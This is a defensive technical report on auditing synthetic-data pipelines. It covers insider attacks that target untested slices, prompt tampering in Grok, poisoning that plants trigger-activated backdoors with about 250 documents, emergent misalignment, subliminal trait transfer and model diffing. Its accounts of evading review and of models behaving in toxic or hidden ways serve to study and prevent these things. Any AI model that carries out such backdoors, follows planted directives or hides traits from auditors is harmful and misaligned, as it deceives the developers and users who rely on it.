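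Neither rate measures missed shifts, so a reviewer has to weigh missed shifts against the time spent on false alarms. Suppose one candidate in 20 contains a harmful shift of 0.5 in one of 100 slices, each slice has 63 items per version, and checking a flagged slice takes half an hour. Without correction, the reviewer spends about 2.5 hours per candidate on false alarms and catches 80% of the harmful shifts. With Bonferroni, false alarms take almost no time, but the reviewer catches only 25%. Skipping the correction therefore catches one more harmful shift in every 36 candidates and adds about 90 hours of checking. It is the better choice if a missed shift would take more than 90 hours of work to fix, which is likely when fixing it means rebuilding a dataset and retraining a model.

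Two-stage testing largely removes the conflict when extra items are easy to produce. The screen can be lenient because its false alarms waste only computing time, and the confirmation can control the family-wise error rate because only confirmed slices lead to action. However, Benjamini and Hochberg note that too many false leads burden the confirmatory stage. With a screening limit of 0.5, for example, about 50 unchanged slices would go forward, and most of the saving would be lost.

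### When nearly every slice has changed

All these procedures are meant to separate slices that changed from slices that did not. After a broad, legitimate change, such as a new writing model, almost every slice has changed, so a slice's p-value mostly reflects how many items it has.

In the HIV trial, one combination of drugs raised patients' counts of an immune cell by 72 on average, and Wang's method confirmed a benefit in 188 of the 221 groups. The other 33 all had estimated gains of at least 30, but they were mostly small, with a median of 95 patients, compared with a median of 280 for all the groups. Taking "not confirmed" to mean "no benefit" would have mistaken small samples for a lack of effect.

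Comparing a flagged slice with an unflagged one is equally risky. For another drug combination, Wang confirmed a benefit in patients under 40 (a gain of 41) but not in older patients (a gain of 22). The difference between the two age groups had a p-value of 0.17, so the trial does not show that the benefit depended on age.

Testing each slice of a generator's output for a difference from zero can flag the wrong slices. Suppose a new writing model raises scores by 0.3 in 99 slices and lowers them by 0.1 in the last one. With 150 items per version in each slice and no correction, about 73 of the improved slices would have p-values below 0.05, while the damaged slice would have only a 14% chance of having one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure helps little, because its p-value cutoff approaches 0.05 when most slices have changed.

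The reviewer should instead compare each slice's shift with the average shift of the other slices, much as Chung and colleagues compare a slice's errors with those of the remaining records. The damaged slice's shift is then 0.4 below that average, and the uncorrected test has 93% power to detect it. The shifts of the 99 improved slices are almost exactly average, so the test flags few of them. A separate test of the average shift shows whether the new model is better overall.

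With enough items, even trivial differences from the average become significant, so the reviewer also needs a minimum size for the difference. Chung and colleagues' search and Xu and Wu's rule for single questions both include one. Chung and colleagues cite a common convention that calls 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A reviewer might accept a medium shift in film trivia but reject a small one in drug doses.

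Ranking slices by their observed shifts favors chance results, because small slices produce the most extreme estimates. It is safer to flag a slice only if a confidence interval for its difference from the rest lies entirely beyond the minimum difference of interest. This rule requires more data. If the minimum is 0.2 and the true difference is 0.4, a one-sided 5% test needs about 310 items per version for 80% power, before any correction for the number of slices.

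## What if an insider aims a change at slices that nobody examines?

Correcting for multiple testing limits false alarms only among the slices that a reviewer tests. When changes are accidental, a clean result on a varied list of slices is still some evidence about the untested ones, because developers don't choose where their mistakes fall. But an insider who knows which 30 slices the reviewer will test can leave those alone and alter others, and the reviewer will get the same clean result as if nothing had been altered.

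The same problem arises if the list is fixed, the company publishes it, or the author of the change writes it. Such a list still protects the subjects on it, but it gives no assurance about anything else.

Nobody has measured how often insiders try this. In *AI Integrity*, a report on covert changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rate insider attacks as moderately likely. They argue that the threat of prosecution deters some people, but that employees already have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. They also suspect that companies vet data for later training stages less strictly than pre-training data.

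### The chance of testing the altered slice

Suppose a generator has 300 slices of equal size and an insider has altered one of them. A reviewer who draws 30 slices at random has a 30/300 = 10% chance of including the altered one, and with 80% power in each slice, an 8% chance of detecting the change. Knowing the method does not help the insider, because every slice is equally likely to be drawn. If the reviewer instead tests the same 30 slices at every release, an insider who knows the list could alter a slice outside it, and the chance of detection would be zero.

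A random draw works much better against a change that covers several slices. The table gives the chance that the draw includes at least one altered slice.

| Slices altered, out of 300 | 30 slices tested | 100 slices tested | 150 slices tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 87% | 97% |
| 10 | 66% | 98% | 99.9% |

A reviewer can sometimes do better by testing every slice with fewer items than by drawing 30 slices. With 6,300 items per version, the reviewer could test 30 slices with 210 items each, or all 300 with 21 each. Suppose the altered slice has shifted by 0.5 standard deviations and the reviewer flags every slice with a p-value below 0.10. The altered slice has a 10% chance of being among the 30, where 210 items would almost certainly reveal the shift, so the overall chance of detection is about 10%. Testing all 300 flags the altered slice 49% of the time, but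 it also flags about 30 unchanged slices, which the reviewer then has to retest on new items. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, however, testing all 300 flags the altered slice only 17% of the time, compared with 10% for an unchanged slice.

So when reviewers can list all the slices, covering the whole list thinly is a good start. But an insider may target a slice that isn't on the list. The generator with 50 topics, 20 personas and 10 instruction types has 10,000 three-way combinations, and 30 random ones cover 0.3% of them. Testing whole topics instead would include every combination, but each topic contains 200 of them, so a shift of 0.5 in one combination moves its topic's mean by only 0.0025. Detecting that shift would take about 2.5 million items per version from that topic alone.

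Reviewers can draw slices at random but give those with the most potential for harm a higher chance of being tested. Suppose 50 of the 300 slices concern subjects where a change could do serious harm. If reviewers draw 15 of those 50 and 15 of the other 250, each high-harm slice has a 30% chance of being tested and each of the others has a 6% chance. The insider still cannot count on any slice being skipped.

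Repeated draws also help if an alteration gets through and stays in the generator. With a fresh draw of 30 slices at each release, the chance that the reviewer has tested the altered slice at least once passes 50% after seven releases and 90% after 22. This works only if the reviewer compares each release with a frozen reference from before the alteration, because the last approved version would already contain it. By the time the reviewer finds the change, developers may have trained several models on the data.

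### Countermeasures and the gaps they close

Because random testing is weak against a narrow change, reviewers need other measures alongside it.

| Countermeasure | Gap it closes | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author chooses the slices | The author leaves the altered slice off the list | Slices that the second person does not think of |
| A program draws held-back slices after the freeze | The author knows the list in advance | Most of the slices outside the draw |
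| The reviewer traces the edit to the slices it affects | The altered slice is too rare for a random draw to find | A change inside the writing model, whose effects nobody can read from the edit |
| The reviewer tests the residual slice | The altered items belong to no named slice | A small shift diluted by the other unlabelled items |
| An independent party regenerates the data from approved code | The tested output differs from the shipped output | A harmful edit that reviewers approved |

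Having a second person choose the slices is cheap, but it helps little if that person uses the same list every time. A *held-back slice*, which the author of a change does not know will be tested, removes that predictability. The timing of the draw is important:

1. The author submits the candidate version. A program stores it and calculates its *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The hash has to cover the prompts, seed lists, filters, settings and writing model.
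2. After this freeze, another program draws the held-back slices by a written rule, using a random number that did not exist when the author submitted.
3. Someone other than the author runs both versions on new seeds from those slices.
4. If the author edits the candidate, its hash changes and the reviewer makes a new draw.
5. The reviewer records every result, including those for candidates that the author later withdrew.

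If the draw came before the freeze, an author who learned the result could still change the candidate. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, similarly suggests that audits of trained models let the defenders "move last", after the attackers have finished.

A reviewer can create held-back slices without relying on the generator's labels, by asking whom a covert change might benefit and writing seeds about those people, companies or governments. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors did better when they knew whom a model secretly served, although detection rates remained low overall. The reviewer could then count how often each generator version's texts favour each name.

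Of these measures, only tracing an edit can cover every combination with little effort. It also shows which slices should stay the same, so a difference in one of them suggests a cause outside the declared edit.

An insider might also be able to alter the judge model or the filter, which would make the test results unreliable. People who cannot edit the generator should therefore control the tools that score a candidate. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking filters by planting known bad samples. If a filter that used to reject those samples now lets them through, someone may have tampered with it. Reviewers can check a judge in the same way, by confirming at each review that it still gives low scores to a saved set of faulty items.

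### When a change bypasses review: Grok in May 2025

Measures that test a candidate change work only if someone submits the change for approval. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, without authorisation. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that someone had "circumvented" the company's code review process for prompt changes.

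Grok then began telling users about alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Most of the questions that prompted these replies were about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, video games and a streaming service's new name, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and that it appeared far more often than intended.

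Alternatively, the spread may have been deliberate. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* recounts that Grok told users its instructions required it to express this view even in reply to unrelated questions. But chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour, and xAI did not publish the altered text, name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. The motive is also unknown.

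The incident involved a live prompt, not training data, so it is only indirect evidence about generators. The difference matters for detection because users read Grok's replies within minutes, while nobody may ever read most of the items in a synthetic dataset. The change was also conspicuous because it showed up in answers to unrelated questions. If Grok had given the new response only to people who asked about South African politics, far fewer users would have seen it, and some might have taken it for the model's usual answer.

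Slice testing at the approval stage could not have caught this edit, because the edit never reached that stage. A program that compared the hash of the live prompt with that of the approved one every few minutes would have detected the change soon after 3:15 a.m., whatever the topic and however rarely it came up. In a statement published nearly two days after the change, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

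### Regenerating the data from approved code

A synthetic dataset can go wrong in the same way. A reviewer might approve the candidate version after testing a sample from it. Someone could then run a slightly different program or edit the finished file. The test result would be correct, but only for data that no model was trained on.

*Independent regeneration* closes this gap. Someone who did not write the change takes the approved version from storage, checks its hash, and runs it to produce the dataset. The author has no write access to the machine or the output.

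It is better for developers to train on a dataset generated by an independent party than on one generated by the author. The reviewer can then draw the candidate's test items directly from that dataset and generate matching baseline items from the same seeds. For rare slices, the reviewer can have the same party generate extra items with the same frozen program. Letting the author produce the dataset and having a second person regenerate it as a check works poorly when the generator's output is random, because two honest runs give different texts. The second person could compare the runs statistically, but a narrow alteration would be as hard to find as before.

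Once the dataset exists, hashes protect it far better than statistics could. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, a hash calculated before they altered the training data would have stopped matching after a single edit, however large the dataset was. A few malicious items can be enough to compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

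A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as when the program calculated the hash. The independent party should therefore calculate it as soon as generation ends, and the training team should check it again just before training. For the time in between, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and a rule that more than one person must authorise any change to a dataset. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation and recording which model wrote each synthetic item, so that investigators can trace a suspicious item back to the step that produced it.

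Regeneration has to include every part of the program. In July 2025, Grok began posting replies with Nazi references, some of them unprompted. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the episode to an update in an upstream part of the bot's code. The company did not describe it as an insider's work, but the episode shows that a change in the code that supplies a model's input can change its output. If an independent party rebuilds the prompts but loads the seed lists from a folder that anyone can edit, the result is no more trustworthy than the folder. A hosted writing model is harder to check, because the developer cannot hash weights that another company holds and has to rely on comparing output.

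None of this helps if reviewers approved a harmful edit, since rerunning the pipeline faithfully will reproduce it exactly. The procedure also takes time, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. Forethought expects that companies will probably keep tamper-proof records of all their training data by the time such attacks could be catastrophic. But in January 2026, its author suspected that leading developers still relied on audits of the finished model, without reliable protection against someone swapping in a different model.

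### Should reviewers keep their tests secret?

Keeping a test secret seems sensible if an insider could otherwise try one change after another against it. Forethought suggests that companies should perhaps "silo" some details of their audits if research shows that attackers gain a very strong advantage from practising against them. For data filters, Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole filtering process. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, said it kept the details of its evaluation methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aimed to publish only some of its results.

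Secrecy also has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing up knowledge lowers productivity, which could make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. Those people are insiders too, and Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Outsiders also can't tell a demanding secret test from a weak one.

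Outsiders have found unauthorised changes that internal review did not stop. In February 2025, three months before the South Africa incident, an xAI employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that X users found the line because they could read Grok's prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. Slice testing is meant to find narrow edits like this, but users found this one by reading the prompt, without any sampling. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

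Publishing one component of a system leaves the others hidden. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that a prompt is only one way to steer a chatbot. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests the company may have used other controls, such as further training, but it infers this from Grok's answers.

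Reviewers can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness when choosing slices. They can publish the rule for drawing held-back slices, the sample sizes, the power of each test and the results of past reviews. They can also make the draw itself public if it takes place after the freeze. A public source of random numbers would let outsiders repeat the draw and confirm that nobody had removed a slice from it. The change's author would see the list at the same time as everyone else, when any further edit would change the candidate's hash. Random tests may also deter an insider who faces dismissal or prosecution, but only if the insider knows about them.

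The argument for secrecy is stronger for the measures than for the slices. A company can list 300 slices and draw from them at random, but it has no complete list of the properties a text might have. The judge's rubric and the words reviewers count also tend to stay the same between releases, so an author who submits many candidates could gradually learn what they cover. A company could publish its standard measures and let an outside auditor add a few secret ones, revealed only after the decision. The auditor would need access to both versions' output, and someone else would have to check the auditor's work occasionally.

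## How well does a comparison of the data predict the trained model?

All the tests described so far examine the generator's text, but developers need to know how a model will behave after training on it. Text that passes these tests does not always produce a model that behaves as expected. When Yan and colleagues altered examples about one topic, the trained model changed mainly on that topic, so comparing slices of the data would have pointed to the topic where the model changed most. In other experiments, a tiny number of items changed a model, training on one subject affected behavior on unrelated ones, or a trait passed to a model through text that looked ordinary.

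### A few hundred items can be enough

The experiment with 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant one narrow behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase while behaving normally otherwise. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents and trained three models for each combination.

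Training on 100 documents did not produce the behaviour, but training on 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the documents' share of the training tokens, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers use synthetic instructions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Whether the training worked depended mainly on the number of altered examples, and increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

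The figure of 250 is not a general safety limit. Producing gibberish after a trigger is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that more complex behaviours and larger models may follow a different pattern. Some behaviours may need fewer examples. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack that needed only 100 instruction-tuning examples to give chosen phrases a negative meaning. They did not test whether the gibberish behaviour would survive later stages of training, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that behaviours planted in pre-training survived clean later stages in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

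General damage to a model does seem to depend on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise roughly followed a power law:

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ

The constants C and a changed with model size and training length. A reviewer can therefore reasonably use percentages to judge overall quality, but also needs counts to judge whether the model might learn a specific behaviour.

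If a reviewer skips every slice with less than 0.1% of the items, a skipped slice in a dataset of 10 million items could hold almost 10,000, or almost 40 times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed. It would be better to skip a slice only if its share and its item count are both small. The reviewer should also convert equivalence margins to item counts, since a margin of 2 percentage points in a slice of 100,000 items permits 2,000 changed items.

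Sampling cannot rule out small counts. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen items has a property, the 95% upper limit on its share is about 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 such items in the dataset of 10 million. If the reviewer can name the property, a program can scan every finished item for it instead. But a classifier's precision falls when the property is rare, as in the drug-dose example. With 250 real cases and one false flag per 1,000 items, only 2.4% of the flagged items would be real cases.

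### Training on one subject can change behaviour on others

A slice test can also correctly identify a change in the data and still be misleading about the trained model. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding answers with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models later behaved in toxic and problematic ways on general prompts unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues named *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. It did not arise when the researchers trained on secure code, or on the insecure code presented as teaching material.

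If a candidate version made a generator's coding answers insecure, a suitable test would flag the coding slice and correctly find no change in the text of the medical or history slices. A model trained on that data might still answer medical or history questions differently. OpenAI's creature words are a milder example of a habit that spread beyond the persona that training rewarded.

Researchers dispute how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original result relied on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards for interesting behaviour. These gave a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. To compare models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 neutral sentence openings, had each model complete each one three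 times, and had a judge model score the completions from 0 to 10.

The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Misalignment also tended to appear late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of about 40 with no detectable change elsewhere, and its other answers worsened sharply after that. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training earlier.

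Other studies suggest caution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on open models in which misalignment rates were well under 1% and even the "teaching material" version raised the rate significantly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly reverses the effect, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length.

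In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, each model trained only on code, whereas a slice of generated data would be mixed with other training data, which may weaken the effect. Even so, a harmful change in one slice could still affect the model's behavior outside that slice.

### Traits that readers cannot see in the text

In *subliminal learning*, described by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait. In one experiment, a "teacher" model that was fond of cats generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every output that contained anything else. A "student" model trained on the remaining outputs became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The researchers did not observe the effect when the teacher and student were made from different base (pre-trained) models.

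A reviewer who measured topic, stance and quality in such data would find no difference in any slice. A two-sample test might find one, because the trait slightly alters which numbers the teacher chooses. But harmless edits also change a generator's word choices, and the reviewer could not tell from a list of numbers that the difference concerned cats.

The effect appears to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A model trained on data from a teacher model with a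 preference for wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in about 13% when tested without one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

These results may not apply to every model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a commercial service whose training method is not public. Nief and colleagues therefore could not check whether LoRA was also responsible for the effect in those models.

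For a reviewer, the most useful warning sign is a shared base model. If a candidate switches to a writing model built on the same base as the model developers plan to train, clean slice results on the text deserve less trust. A writing model with a different base would remove the condition under which researchers have observed the effect.

### Training a model on each version's data

The obvious reply to all three problems is to train models on both versions' data and compare the models. A *proxy run* does this with a smaller model than the one that developers intend to release:

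1. Generate several datasets with each version of the generator.
2. Train one small model on each dataset, with the same settings and for the same number of steps.
3. Put the same test questions to every model. Include subjects that the edit should not affect, because behaviour can spread.
4. For each slice of questions, compare the average score of the models trained on candidate data with that of the models trained on baseline data.

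The slices are now groups of test questions. The earlier advice on choosing slices and correcting for many tests still applies.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it therefore grows with the square of the parameter count, and a 600-million-parameter model takes about 1/470 as much compute to train as a 13-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples and 43 training steps per model.

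One training run per version is rarely enough, because two models trained on equivalent data will differ by chance. In one run, the insecure code worsened Llama 3.1 70B by a significant 2.06 points on Schreiber and Goldstein's ten-point scale, but in the other it worsened the model by 0.99 points, which was not significant.

All the answers come from the same trained model, so asking more questions does not remove this noise. The sample size is the number of models. The table shows the cost of training the 600-million-parameter proxies and the smallest difference that a comparison can detect with 80% power at the 5% level, in units of the standard deviation between runs.

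| Models trained per version | Smallest detectable difference | Total cost, as a share of one 13-billion-parameter run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.3% |

If a slice score typically varies by 2 points between runs, a comparison using three models per version can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Correcting for testing several slices raises that threshold.

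Each model should have its own freshly generated dataset. Nief and colleagues found that regenerating the data changed the strength of subliminal learning much more than retraining on the same data. If ten models are trained on one baseline dataset and ten on one candidate dataset, a clear difference between the groups could therefore come from those particular datasets rather than from the pipeline versions. Training models on separate baseline datasets also serves as a same-version run.

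A proxy run should use the real training settings where possible. One that stopped at step 8 would have missed the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. One that used LoRA might show subliminal learning that would not occur if the developer later trained all the weights. Answer length can also mislead, so if the candidate's answers are shorter, the reviewer could train another model on length-matched samples to see whether the difference remains.

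### Do small models predict large ones?

Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter models learned the gibberish behaviour from the same number of documents as models 20 times larger. With 250 documents, the smallest models learned it later and less strongly than the others, but still clearly. Lago and colleagues also cite some evidence, from a 2024 study by Mekala and colleagues, that measurements from small models' training can help to select data for larger models.

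Emergent misalignment is a counterexample, because a reviewer who relied on an 8-billion-parameter proxy would probably have approved the insecure-code training data that produces it in larger models. Every open model that showed it consistently after training on insecure code had more than 200 billion parameters, and the smallest models in the study showed almost no effect. In a 20-billion-parameter model, the effect was reversed, and the insecure-code version scored 0.97 points better. Across 13 models, the correlation between size and the severity of the effect was 0.67.

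Results were different when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became significantly more misaligned, so testing a small proxy would have revealed a problem. But misalignment correlated even more strongly with model size, at 0.90, so relying on the small model would have meant underestimating how serious the problem was. The test questions about harm and safety were also closer in subject to medical advice than to code, which may have made the effect easier to detect.

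Two other results support this. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, both constants of the power law increased with model size, so a curve fitted to a small model does not directly predict the damage to a large one. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of altered data faster than smaller ones did.

If subliminal learning requires the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to share a base model, a small proxy built on a different base model cannot show the effect, however many times the reviewer repeats the run.

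A harmful change in a small model is therefore a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence about a large model. Proxy models of two or three sizes can show whether an effect grows with size, though they would not reveal one that begins only above 200 billion parameters. For high-harm subjects, a developer can instead briefly fine-tune the full-size model on each version's data. This uses the right base model and size, but the short run may not reproduce the data's effect in a much larger training mix.

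### Measuring how a model learns each item

The final scores discard what happened during training. Lago and colleagues record the probability that a model gives to the correct label of each training item, at several points in the run, and calculate three numbers:

- *Confidence* is the mean of those probabilities.
- *Variability* is their standard deviation.
- *Correctness* is the fraction of the time that the model's first choice is the correct label.

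If the probabilities for an item with two possible labels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, its confidence is 0.58, its variability is 0.26 and its correctness is 0.6. Items with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard, and those with high variability are ambiguous.

Lago and colleagues compare two datasets using the *Wasserstein distance* and *Cliff's delta*. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to match the other. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random item from one dataset has a higher value than a random item from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. If the candidate item has the higher confidence in 60% of pairs and the baseline item in 40%, Cliff's delta is 0.2. Lago and colleagues apply both measures to data from different writing models and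 from four prompts per task, and changes to the writing model or prompt are the kinds of change that come up for approval.

A reviewer could calculate these numbers within a slice. A slice of 200 items would give 200 measurements per run instead of one average score, although they would all share that run's noise. If confidence fell only on SQLite queries, for instance, the candidate's answers to them might have become inconsistent. The reviewer would have to adapt the method to open-ended text, because Lago and colleagues used tasks with a known correct label, such as sentiment classification and grammatical analysis. The measures also show only how easily a model learns an item, so they could miss a consistent bias towards one laptop manufacturer, which may be just as easy to learn as neutral advice.

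### Comparing the models' internal activations

Another way to compare two trained models is to look at their *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads text. This does not require the reviewer to guess which behaviour has changed. A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, by learning one set of features that describes the activations of both. For each feature it learns a vector in each model, d₁ and d₂, and their lengths show how far the feature belongs to the first model:

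relative length = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means only the first model has it.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, without choosing any topics in advance. Strengthening or weakening such features changed the models' answers in the expected way.

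Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken built a version that reserves some features for each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the new version recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because missing a difference is worse than flagging a false one in a safety audit.

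This comparison could still miss a rare slice. Half of the text came from general web pages and half from chats. A subject that made up 0.001% of it would supply only about 1,000 of the 100 million pairs, so a reviewer would need to add text from the slices of interest. Models trained separately on the same data will also differ internally, so the reviewer should first compare two baseline models to see how many "exclusive" features arise by chance.

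*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. These activations might help a reviewer choose which questions to test the proxies on.

However, internal differences do not always mean that models behave differently. Rao and colleagues followed models through repeated rounds of harmful and corrective training and found that abrupt internal changes, which earlier studies had linked to misalignment, did not consistently coincide with misaligned answers. A reviewer who finds a new feature therefore still has to write questions that should bring it out and compare the two models' answers.
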